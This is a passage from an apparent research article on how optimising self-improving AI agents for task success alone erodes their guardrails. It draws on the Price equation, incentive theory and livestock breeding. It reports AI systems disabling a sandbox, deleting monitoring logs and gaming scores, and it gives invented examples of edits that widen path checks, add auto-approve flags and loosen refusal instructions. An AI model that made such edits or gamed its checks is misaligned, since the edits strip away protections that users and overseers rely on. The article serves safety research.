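# Safety Degradation under Capability-Only Selection: How Optimising AI Agents for Task Success Can Erode Their Guardrails

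## Agents, their guardrails and the loop that improves them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. Given a goal such as fixing a bug or cancelling a booking, the agent reads files, runs commands, calls other programs and uses the results to choose its next step, often over dozens of steps. Developers give agents instructions and technical limits to keep them from doing harm. For example, an agent may have to refuse certain requests, stay out of certain folders and get a person to confirm deletions.

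Since about 2023 researchers have also built programs that improve agents automatically. Such a program edits an agent, tests the edited version on a set of tasks and keeps it if it scores higher. When the score counts only solved tasks, an edit that weakens a safety rule can pass the test and carry over into every later version. Capability-only selection means keeping or discarding versions by task success alone. It can lead to safety degradation, the gradual loss of protection.

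### The model and its harness

An agent consists of a language model, which is a large file of numerical weights that turns text into more text, and a harness, which is everything else. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) defines the harness as the code that organises prompts, calls tools, manages context and controls execution. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes permission policies, so under its definition many of an agent's safety rules are in the harness.

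An agent can therefore improve through changes to its model's weights or to its harness. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, where they call the harness a scaffold, and describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. Such changes can also produce large gains. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raised a coding agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, from 20% to 50% by changing only the code around a frozen model.

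### Three guardrails

A guardrail is any part of an agent that exists to prevent harm. The three examples below are invented, but guardrails like them are common.

A refusal instruction is a passage in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before each task:

```
Decline any request to damage systems or data the user does not own.
If you are unsure who owns them, ask before acting.
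```

This guardrail works only to the extent that the model follows it. An edit can weaken it without deleting it, for example by changing the second line to "ask only if you cannot proceed".

The next guardrail is code inside the tool that reads and writes files:

```
if not path.resolve().is_relative_to(WORKSPACE):
    raise PermissionError("path is outside the workspace")
```

The first line resolves the path and checks whether it is inside the agent's workspace folder. If it is not, the second line stops the operation, whatever text the model has produced. A small edit can break this check. For example, if the edited code compares only the beginning of the unresolved path, a path that starts with the workspace folder and then leaves it with `../..` will pass.

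Sometimes the protection lies in a word that is missing from a command:

```
command = ["terraform", "destroy"]  # no "-auto-approve"
run(command, cwd=WORKSPACE)
```

Terraform is a program that sets up and takes down servers. Before it destroys anything, it waits for someone to type "yes", unless the command includes the flag `-auto-approve`. Other flags switch off a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

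*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) reports an edit of this last kind. In this early experiment, a language model rewrote the program directing its rewrites. The starting code set `use_sandbox=True` and included a comment forbidding changes to that setting. One rewritten version changed the value to `False`, with a comment that presented the change as a way to make scoring more efficient.

### One turn of the loop

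The Self-Harness system of Zhang and colleagues shows in detail how an improvement loop works. In one experiment, the model was MiniMax M2.5 and the tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent works by typing commands into a terminal. The researchers kept the model's weights and the grading fixed, so they could attribute changes in the results to the harness.

In each turn of the loop, the agent first attempts the tasks with its current harness. The system then groups the failures by cause. MiniMax, for example, often explored at length and finished without producing the output file the task required.

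The proposer is the model or program that writes the edits. In Self-Harness it is the same model that solves the tasks. It receives the grouped failures, the parts of the harness it may change, a record of behaviour to preserve and summaries of earlier attempts. It then writes several small edits, each aimed at one cause of failure. One edit for MiniMax added an instruction to create a first version of the output file as early as possible. Another added a warning, shown after 50 tool messages, to stop repeating the same failed path.

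Each edit produces a variant, an edited version of the agent, and the version it came from is its parent. The variant runs on two groups of tasks: "held-in" tasks, whose failures the proposer has read about, and "held-out" tasks, which the proposer never sees. The acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether a variant replaces its parent, then compares the two. Write Δ_in and Δ_out for the number of tasks the variant passes minus the number its parent passes, in the held-in and held-out groups. The gate accepts the variant if

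Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0.

To be accepted, a variant must do no worse on either group and better on at least one. The system merges the edits that pass into a new harness, which becomes the parent in the next turn. Rejected edits stay in a log and have no further effect on the harness. A chain of accepted versions, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, is called a lineage. With the final harness in this lineage, MiniMax passed 53.9% of its attempts, up from 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, and the final harness beat the first in all nine combinations.

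Suppose that one helpful edit had also replaced a path check with the weaker comparison described above. The gate considers only pass counts. If none of the tasks gives the agent a reason to leave its workspace, the weaker check changes no count, so the gate accepts the edit for its helpful half and the weaker check enters the next harness. We can't tell from the published runs whether this would happen in practice, because they began from a minimal harness whose short prompt contained no refusal instruction that an edit could remove. The authors warn that higher-stakes changes would need stronger gates than a rule that pass rates must not fall.

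### What existing systems edit and score

Self-Harness restricts its proposer to declared settings, such as instructions, tools and verification guidance, and scores the number of tasks passed. Other systems draw the boundary elsewhere:

- GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, edits only prompts and scores them on the task's own metric, such as exact matches or pass rate.
- AFlow, by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, edits prompts and the code that links one model call to the next, and scores performance on a validation set.
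- ADAS, by Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, has a "meta agent" write the function that defines a new agent, and scores its accuracy or a similar measure on validation tasks.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own codebase, including its tools and workflow, and scores the share of coding problems solved.

These boundaries determine which guardrails are at risk. GEPA can rewrite a refusal instruction but not a path check in a file tool's code. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite both if they are in its codebase, but the sandbox Zhang and colleagues ran it in was outside that codebase.

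The systems also differ in which variants they keep. GEPA adds a new prompt to its pool only if it beats its parent on a small batch of tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every working agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. It then picks parents with a probability that rises with their score and falls with the number of offspring they already have, so it still selects for task success.

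Xu's loop, by contrast, accepts a new harness if it passes a few engineering checks, such as a limit on added lines and a complete trial run with a mock model. Scores influence the result only because the proposer reads them before editing. One of the four models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, ended with a harness that scored lower than the one it started with. A guardrail could also disappear in such a loop, but the cause would be the proposer's choice of edit, since no gate compares scores.

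### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting capability-only selection to erode guardrails rests on four premises:

1. Edits can reach the guardrails.
2. The score does not register their loss.
3. Removing a guardrail sometimes raises the score, or the gate is noisy enough to accept the removal by chance.
4. Later versions inherit the edits that the gate accepts.

Zhang and colleagues warned in their discussion of the Darwin Gödel Machine that changes made purely for benchmark performance might introduce vulnerabilities, and that a loop whose benchmarks leave out safety could amplify the problem over successive generations. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that once an agent can redesign itself, its guardrails, permission checks and isolation boundaries are no longer fixed and become things to optimise.

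Whether edits can reach the guardrails depends on the agent's design, and some designers deliberately allow it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave their agent an overseer, a separate model call that checks the agent's work every 30 seconds by default and can cancel it if it has gone off course. They made the overseer editable along with the rest of the agent.

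Their score also illustrates the second premise. It combines benchmark performance p (from 0 to 1), cost c in dollars and time t in seconds:

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300)).

Under the formula, losing a guardrail lowers the score only if the loss affects performance, cost or time. Leaving out safety is common. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the general goal of such loops as maximising expected task success within a token budget, subject to a gate against regressions on held-out tasks, and it too has no safety term. Optimisers tend to sacrifice what they do not measure, but the tasks themselves can penalise the loss of a guardrail, for example if a test fails whenever the agent writes outside its workspace. Hu and colleagues list safety among the objectives that a score could include, although their own experiments maximised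 performance.

A guardrail can lower an agent's score simply by taking time. Under the formula above, saving 30 seconds per problem is worth 0.025, as much as solving five more problems in every hundred. An edit that removes a half-minute confirmation step therefore raises the score even if the agent solves nothing new, so the loop selects against the guardrail. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* reports a similar case. When the experimenters did not strictly enforce limits on the number of calls a program could make, most programs at first respected them, but the few that ignored them performed better, so the loop ranked them higher. Those limits were budgets, and breaking them harmed nobody, but a safety rule that lowers performance would face the same selection pressure.

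Agents can lose a guardrail by chance, even when removing it does not improve task success. An agent's performance varies between runs, so a variant may beat its parent by luck. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested a gate that accepts any variant that solves more tasks than its parent in a batch of 40. The gate accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. It can accept the deletion of a guardrail in the same way if the deletion has almost no effect on task success. Liu and Long call such losses "drift", a term borrowed from population genetics.

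Guardrail losses accumulate because later agents inherit from earlier ones. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) observes that later agents inherit useful capabilities together with the assumptions behind them. A later edit could restore a lost guardrail, but if the guardrail takes time or blocks a few tasks, restoring it will lower the same score that favoured removing it.

The four premises show that erosion is possible but not how often it happens, and the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. So and colleagues ran GEPA three times on task success alone, starting from a harness with written rules about other people's login credentials, and every rule survived word for word. A weaker model nevertheless misused credentials when it ran in two of the three final harnesses. *Your Agent May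 Misevolve* (2025), which tested AFlow, did find that refusals fell markedly.

### Gaming the score and sabotage

Reward hacking, or gaming the score, is one of two better-known problems that resemble this one. A system gets a high mark without doing what the mark was meant to measure. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* reports a clear case in which a program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the grading code calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000%. The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its score in a separate experiment, by removing the logging that a hallucination detector relied on. Capability-only selection can remove a guardrail even when the grading is correct. The agent can really solve more tasks and still have lost a path check that no task exercised.

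The difference affects which remedy works. Shah and Kathrotia, who treat benchmark gaming and tampering with the evaluator as failures in their own right, recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. This protects the score, but the proposer can still rewrite a refusal instruction in the harness.

An agent can lose a guardrail without deliberate sabotage by a person or a model. Lin and colleagues focus largely on attackers who plant harmful content that a self-improving agent then preserves, and a model with aims of its own might also weaken its limits deliberately. In the STOP experiment, fewer than 1% of 10,000 rewrites produced by GPT-4 tried to run code outside the sandbox. The researchers found nothing openly malicious in the model's plans. Where the sandbox was removed, the reason given in the comments was efficiency or something similar,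 though the researchers add that a model's "intent" is ill-defined. A proposer may delete a slow confirmation step simply to save time, and a reviewer who looks only for signs of bad intent would let the edit pass.

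## Why an optimiser gives up what it does not measure

An optimiser can change a property that its score leaves out. Animal breeders know this effect well, because selecting for one trait often shifts others. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates change caused by selection from change caused by other things.

### The Price equation

The equation is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

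In an improvement loop, let z be the number of intact guardrails in a variant and w its task score. Assume for now that a variant's number of offspring is proportional to its score. A bar marks an average over all variants, so w̄ is the average score and Δz̄ is the change in the average number of intact guardrails from one generation to the next.

Cov(w, z), the covariance of score and guardrails, measures the effect of selection. Each variant's difference from the average score is multiplied by its difference from the average number of guardrails, and the covariance is the average of these products. It is negative if variants with high scores tend to have fewer guardrails.

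The term E(wΔz) measures the effect of edits. Δz is the average number of guardrails in a variant's offspring minus the number in the variant itself. If every offspring has lost one guardrail, Δz is −1. E is the average over all variants, and w gives high scorers more weight because they have more offspring.

The selection term takes one line to derive, and *The Price Equation Program* gives a general version. If offspring copied their parents exactly, the new average would be E(wz)/w̄, which weights each variant's guardrails by its share of the offspring. Subtracting the old average gives

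E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ = (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, the equation applies to any characteristic of two sets of entities separated in time or space. These can be two generations of software agents, because nothing in the derivation depends on genes.

### Four variants

Take four variants with the following guardrails and scores:

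| Variant | Guardrails (z) | Score (w) | Share of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4 | 20% |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 30% |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| D | 3 | 0.5 | 25% |

The average number of guardrails is 2.5 and the average score is 0.5. To find the covariance, we multiply each agent's deviations from these two averages and take the mean of the products. The product is −0.05 for both A and B, and zero for C and D because their scores are average, so the covariance is −0.025. Dividing this by the average score gives −0.05, so selection alone lowers the average from 2.5 to 2.45 guardrails.

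Now suppose that edits also remove an average of 0.1 guardrails per offspring, whatever the parent's score, as would happen if one offspring in ten lost a guardrail. Then E(wΔz) is 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, and dividing by the average score gives a further change of −0.1. The average number of guardrails falls to 2.35, and two thirds of the loss comes from the edits.

Many loops select more harshly than this. If a loop kept only B, the average would drop to 2 before any further edits, and selection would remove ten times as many guardrails with the same four scores. The equation still holds if w stands for the number of offspring, which is one for B and zero for the others.

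### When guardrails cost success, do nothing or help

Let b be the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, in other words the change in score that goes with one more guardrail. Let δ be the number of guardrails that edits remove per offspring, again independently of score. Since Cov(w, z) equals b times the variance of z, the Price equation becomes

Δz̄ = b·Var(z)/w̄ − δ.

If guardrails reduce task success, b is negative and selection adds to the losses from edits. The table shows this case, with b at −0.1 and the variance at 0.25. The variance matters because selection can only choose between variants that differ. While every variant still has all its guardrails, an edit must remove one before selection can spread the loss, however much the guardrails reduce success.

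If guardrails make no difference to success, b is zero and the average number of guardrails falls by δ per generation. A loss of 0.1 from an average of 2.5 gives each guardrail a 4% chance of being lost in each generation, so half of them disappear in about 17 generations. Edits will probably remove guardrails more often than they add them, because a lineage that starts with a full set has more to lose than to gain, and a proposer that reads only about failed tasks is unlikely to add new ones. Drift will also move the covariance away from zero in any one generation, by an amount that depends on the acceptance gate.

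If guardrails and success rise together, b is positive and selection counteracts the losses, but it may not fully offset them. Swapping the scores of A and B in the table changes the effect of selection from −0.05 to +0.05, but edits still remove 0.1, so the average falls to 2.45. For the average to stay the same, each extra guardrail would have to go with a score 0.2 higher.

The Price equation is true by the definition of its terms, so it cannot by itself show which case applies to a given loop. After a run, researchers can use it to work out how much of a loss came from selection and how much from edits. They can use it to predict the loss before a run only if they already know the covariance and what the edits tend to do.

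The covariance also has to come from variants that compete for offspring in the same improvement loop. *Price's equation made clear* points out that every kind of selection can be written as a covariance, but that many covariances have nothing to do with selection. For example, if a survey of commercial agents found that the safest ones also solved the most tasks, this would not give the value of b for an improvement loop, because no loop selected among those products.

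### A theorem about incomplete objectives

There are theoretical reasons to expect a negative covariance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that optimises only some of the things its owner cares about. It describes the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L. The owner's utility U rises with every attribute, but limited resources mean that a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy, an objective that covers fewer than L attributes, and keeps increasing it.

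Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. That would improve the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable and the gains elsewhere large. The second theorem therefore gives the condition under which optimisation is sure to do harm. If a missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the owner's utility down to any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy covers. This holds exactly when, for every utility level, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any big enough change to the world must make it either impossible or bad.

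Diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition, given some technical assumptions. As an attribute grows, the utility the owner gains per unit of resources must keep falling towards zero. Utility and resource use must also each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and every further unit of an attribute must use at least some fixed amount of resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimising only revenue and engagement raises these two to about 7.1 and brings the other two to zero, which reduces utility to 14.1. In the paper's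 simulation, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, so early results from such a system would look good.

The model also includes two remedies. If the robot has to keep every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain for the owner. Alternatively, the owner can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the robot moves slowly between revisions and never wastes resources. If it could waste resources, it could give up a great deal of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the owner's safest choice would be to switch it off at once.

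### Paying for the measurable task

Economists had studied a similar problem decades earlier, with employees rather than robots. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking. If the bonus for high scores is large, teachers may shift their attention to what the tests cover.

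In their model, the teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-level thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer sees only a noisy measure of t₁ and pays a bonus of α₁ per unit of it. If the teacher does some of both kinds of work, the best bonus is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it, r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. The important term, C₁₂, describes how work on one task affects the cost of more work on the other. When it is positive, the tasks compete for the teacher's attention and the best bonus is smaller. The best bonus is larger when C₁₂ is negative, because work on one task then makes the other easier.

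If we ignore risk and set B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ to 1, the bonus is 1 − C₁₂, which is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5 and 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough and competes strongly enough with the measured one, the formula gives a negative bonus, so the employer would pay the teacher less for better test results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A building contractor can put effort into finishing on time, which is easy to measure, or into taking care over details, which is not. The contractor does not mind how the effort is divided, but the job is worthless without some care. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the effort away from care. A fixed wage works better because the contractor will do some work without a bonus and has no reason to neglect the details.

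An improvement loop has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because it cannot select without a score. Its developers can weaken the incentive by selecting less harshly or stopping earlier, but this also gives up some of the improvement. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that employers can use constraints in place of incentives, and do so widely where performance is hard to assess. This conclusion applies more easily to a harness, where a constraint would limit what the proposer may edit.

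### Which assumptions hold for a harness

Both models depend on competition for something scarce. Some guardrails compete with task success in this way, such as the slow confirmation step under Robeyns and colleagues' formula. A refusal instruction takes up room in the prompt, and a second model that checks each action costs money.

Other guardrails use almost no time or memory. A path check runs in a tiny fraction of a second, so the argument behind the first theorem fails here, because deleting the check frees no resources for the agent's tasks. A path check can still lower the success rate if it blocks a shortcut, for example when an agent could pass a test by changing a file outside its workspace. If it blocks nothing that would help the agent succeed, its survival depends on how often edits damage it.

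The proposer also has limited attention. If it can make only a few edits per turn and reads only about failed tasks, it will use those edits to fix the failures. It might then add a new tool without the path check that the older tools have. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention factory workers who neglect their machines when their pay depends on output alone. In the same way, a harness could become less safe even if it keeps all its guardrails, because they did not keep up with what the agent can do.

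Diminishing returns are plausible for safety, since a fourth safeguard against the same accident usually adds less than the first. Task scores fit the model less well, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy can always rise if the robot has more resources, but a benchmark score stops at 100%. Once an agent solves every task with its guardrails in place, removing them cannot raise the score unless the score also rewards speed or low cost.

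The theorems also describe where optimisation ends up if it runs long enough to reach the best possible proxy value. Real loops run for a limited number of generations and test only the edits a proposer writes, so a guardrail may well survive a short run even if an unlimited one would remove it.

The amount of harm depends on how unsafe the agent is once all its guardrails are gone. A harness without guardrails still contains a model, which may refuse harmful requests by itself. So and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiments, writing that erosion matters only if three conditions hold together: the model would not avoid the harm by itself, it reliably follows several layers of protection, and a later change makes those layers necessary.

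### Faster-growing animals

Breeders have long selected farm animals on a narrow score. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviews over 100 references on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cows. Breeders had been very successful by their own measure. The growth rate of broilers (chickens raised for meat) rose from about 10 grams a day in 1960 to 45 grams a day in 1996, and the birds needed less feed for each kilogram of weight.

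Broilers bred for fast growth became less healthy. In one comparison, 9.7% of birds from a 1991 commercial strain had died by 42 days of age, against 2.2% of birds from an unselected 1957 line. A shin bone defect affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the unselected birds. The two lines came from different populations, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Rauw and colleagues also cite evidence of a mechanism: fast-growing birds need more oxygen, but selection for growth left them with smaller hearts and lungs relative to their bodies.

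Turkeys provide a cleaner test, because researchers compared a line selected for weight at 16 weeks with an unselected control line. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of the selected birds died, against 1.6% of the controls. When they deliberately exposed birds to another bacterium, *Pasteurella multocida*, 72.1% of the selected birds and 43.6% of the controls died. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a later meta-analysis that found that selection for fast growth in poultry had a large negative effect on immune function.

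Male turkeys also became so heavy that they injured the hens during mating. Normally this would have limited selection for weight, since birds that cannot mate leave no offspring. But breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and kept selecting for it. In the Price equation, they removed a fitness penalty that had kept the covariance from becoming more negative.

The evidence from pigs and cows is mixed. Among boars selected for fast lean growth, 41.5% had weak rear legs, compared with 28.1% of unselected boars, but the effects in young females were smaller. Another experiment found no significant effect on front-leg soundness after five generations. In a 20-year experiment with dairy cows, those in the line selected for milk took an average of 217 days to become pregnant again after calving, while those in the comparison line took 74. That result came from only 20 cows, and a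 study of 625 cows found no significant difference in the trend. Higher milk yield tended to go with more udder infections but fewer ovarian cysts.

Rauw and colleagues suggest that poultry suffered most because breeders selected them almost entirely for body weight, at high intensity and over many short generations. Pig and cattle breeders selected less intensely and for more traits. This fits the theory, although the species differ in many other ways. Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects, and they grant that selection probably had desirable side effects too. Their figures show that large losses can happen but not how common they are.

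Rauw and colleagues explain the losses using the idea that an animal's traits share a limited supply of resources such as energy. Artificial selection directs more of the supply to production, and traits outside the breeding goal are likely to lose resources first. An earlier version of this idea, from 1963, predicts that two traits can rise together if the supply grows, and begin to compete only when it runs short. Dairy records show a similar pattern. Data from before 1970 show little or no link between milk yield and fertility, while studies after 1975, when yields were higher, more often found that high-yielding cows were less fertile.

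Plentiful resources can therefore hide a conflict. *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* asks whether rich feed has led researchers to overlook limits on how much energy animals can take in and process. An agent with ample time and text could likewise keep guardrails that would hinder its task under tighter limits.

The direction of a side effect can also depend on the exact goal. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports that hens with high feed efficiency were less aggressive in one study, whereas selection for egg production made hens more aggressive in another. Neither goal included aggression, so knowing that it was left out would not have been enough to predict the direction of the effect.

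Breeders have since broadened their goals. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes fertility, health and welfare as traits that earlier goals neglected. According to a textbook from the Dutch education platform Groen Kennisnet, selection in dairy cattle moved away from its narrow focus on milk after fertility problems became apparent around 2000. Rauw and colleagues estimated that a new breeding programme takes five to ten years to change the genetic trend in commercial herds. By contrast, a developer who notices that a guardrail is missing can restore the deleted lines in minutes.

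### Hens selected by the cage

Experiments with laying hens show that the result of selection can depend heavily on what the score counts. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the most vicious, and that they peck and even cannibalise the others. A farmer who tries to get more eggs by breeding from the hens that lay the most would therefore be breeding from the most vicious ones. A hen's own egg count does not include the eggs that its victims would have laid.

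In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each cage as a unit. Annual mortality in these cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Over the same period, eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

Selecting individual hens for productivity had the opposite effect. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that when researchers did this starting from the same base population, survival got worse and annual egg production fell.

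Some of the fall in mortality in Muir's experiment might have come from changes in care or surroundings rather than from selection. The unselected control hens lived one to a cage, so the experiment had no unselected group under the same crowded conditions to rule this out. Muir also selected for survival as well as egg production, so the experiment did not test a score that left survival out.

Muir and colleagues made a closer comparison in their own experiment with quail. Over 17 rounds, they selected birds for their weight at 43 days, counting any bird that died earlier as weighing zero. Some birds lived in cages of 16 relatives, others in cages of 16 birds from different families. Among relatives, mortality was 6.6% and weight rose by 1.30 grams per round. In the mixed cages, mortality was 8.5% and weight rose by only 0.13 grams per round.

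Both groups had the same penalty for death. In the mixed cages, however, an aggressive bird mostly lowered other families' scores, while in the family cages it lowered its own family's score. Similarly, if an agent without a path check overwrites another user's files, the damage does not affect its own task score. The damage would show up in a test that scored several agents together in a shared workspace.

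### If capable agents are also safer agents

Competence and safety may usually go together. An agent that keeps track of its location in the file system writes fewer files to the wrong place, and a confirmation step that stops it from deleting its own work also keeps the task from failing. If such cases are typical, Cov(w, z) is positive and selection for task success also protects guardrails. This is a serious objection, and safety and function did rise together in some experiments with evolving agents.

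In theory, an unmeasured trait can improve along with a measured one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer should pay a larger bonus for the measured task if working on it makes the unmeasured one easier. Two traits can also improve together when resources are plentiful. In an improvement loop, if guardrails covary positively with task success, they will become more common as long as selection adds more than edits remove.

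The prediction becomes more specific if we consider each guardrail separately. Let gᵢ be 1 if guardrail i is intact and 0 if it is not. Then z is the sum of all the gᵢ, and

Cov(w, z) = Cov(w, g₁) + Cov(w, g₂) + … + Cov(w, gₙ).

The total can be positive while some of its parts are zero or negative. A check that prevents accidental deletions may help an agent pass its tests and so have a positive covariance. But if the benchmark contains no harmful requests, an instruction to refuse them never earns a point, and it loses points whenever it leads the agent to refuse a harmless task. An agent could therefore become more careful with files and also more willing to help with an attack.

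Before starting a loop, developers can test how selection is likely to affect each guardrail. They can remove one guardrail at a time from the original agent and rerun the benchmark enough times to average out luck. If the score falls, selection should tend to preserve the guardrail. If it rises, selection should tend to remove the guardrail once an edit has produced a variant without it. If the score stays the same, the guardrail's survival depends on how often the proposer's edits weaken or delete it.

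## How edits that weaken guardrails arise

An improvement loop can select only among the edits its proposer writes. Most proposers work from records of failed tasks, in which a guardrail often looks like the cause of the failure. A record may contain an error message, a refusal or a long wait for confirmation, but it rarely shows the harm that the guardrail prevents elsewhere, because most benchmark tasks are harmless.

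### From a failed task to an edit

Xu's proposer reads the complete records of 60 runs, including the agent's commands, their output, the scores and the grader's explanations. It chooses which records to read first and what to change. Other systems sort the failures beforehand. In *ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model reduces each failed run to a symptom and groups the symptoms that seem to share a cause. The model then estimates which group is most worth working on, and an optimiser patches the prompts, tools or control logic. One of the model's criteria is the risk that a fix will break something else. This could protect a guardrail, but only if the model includes safety in that risk without being prompted to, because the feedback in the loop consists of task results.

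The proposer can also misjudge the cause of a problem. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna added a step that deleted older messages from long conversations. The agent then lost information it needed, and its runs became longer. Luna wrongly attributed the extra length to pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 to 48,000 characters over the next three rounds. In tasks with a simulated user, the deletions also removed the user's requests. A user's instruction to leave a certain file alone could disappear in the same way.

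### A path check, step by step

The following example is invented, but each step is ordinary. An agent's workspace is `/home/agent/project`, and its file tool contains the path check described earlier. The agent's task is to repair a function that reads customer orders. The tests use sample orders in `/srv/test-data`, a shared folder that the agent is allowed to read.

The agent tries to open `/srv/test-data/orders.csv` with the file tool. The tool raises an error because the path is outside the workspace. The agent tries twice more, then guesses the file's format and writes a function that fails the tests.

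The proposer finds three copies of the message "path is outside the workspace" in the log, followed by the failed tests. It concludes, correctly, that the path check caused the failure, and rewrites it:

```
ALLOWED_ROOT = Path("/")  # tests may use shared data folders
if not path.resolve().is_relative_to(ALLOWED_ROOT):
    raise PermissionError("path is outside the allowed folder")
```

On Linux, every full path starts with `/`, so the check now accepts everything. The agent reads the sample orders and passes the tests. If the parent solved 20 of 40 tasks and nothing else has changed, the variant solves 21 and the gate accepts it.

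The file tool can now also open the user's private keys and other projects' files, wherever the operating system gives the agent's account access. Because the same tool writes files, the agent can overwrite them too.

A narrower edit that allowed reading only from `/srv/test-data` would also have solved 21 tasks, so the score gives no reason to prefer it. An instruction to generalise might even steer the proposer away from it. Xu, for example, tells the proposer that memorising specific tasks is worthless and that it should look for general improvements. This is sensible advice against overfitting, but permitting one folder looks like a fix for one task, while opening the whole file system looks like a general solution. Once the wider edit is in place, no task fails because of it, so later failure records give the proposer no reason to narrow it.

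### Refusals and confirmation steps

A refusal instruction can weaken in the same way. Suppose a task asks the agent to clear old records from a test database whose owner it does not know. The agent follows its instruction to ask before acting, but nobody answers during an automated test, and the run ends with the records undeleted. From a log showing that the agent asked a question and then did nothing, the proposer infers that the agent is too cautious and changes the instruction to "ask only if you cannot proceed". The agent now deletes the records and the score rises. Even if no task raised a doubt about ownership, the proposer might make the same change while shortening the prompt, and the score would not change.

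The log shows the Terraform command waiting for someone to type "yes" until the time limit runs out. The proposer adds `-auto-approve`, and the task passes. Outside the benchmark, the agent can now, without confirmation, destroy servers that people are using.

Such a fix can also remain in use after the situation that prompted it has passed. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a hypothetical coding agent that gets around a permission check, receives a high task score and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. The agent can then use the skill in later tasks without seeing the original problem. An edit can change what an agent refuses without changing its instructions. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that develops its own code, notes that an agent able to choose its own model could switch to one that refuses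 less.

### Proposers asked to cut costs

So and colleagues studied what proposers do when they can rewrite text freely. They ran 18 loops in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as both agent and proposer. The agent had notes containing login details, and in some tasks a note held another user's working password, which the agent did not need. Four written safeguards discouraged it from using such a password:

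- Each note named its owner.
- The agent could use a login from a note only if it matched the requesting user's own.
- After logging in, the agent had to check whose account it was in.
- A general rule limited the agent to the requesting user's credentials.

The researchers asked the proposer to make the harness cheaper. In four of the 18 loops, they restored the safety text after every edit, so the proposer could weaken that text only in the other 14.

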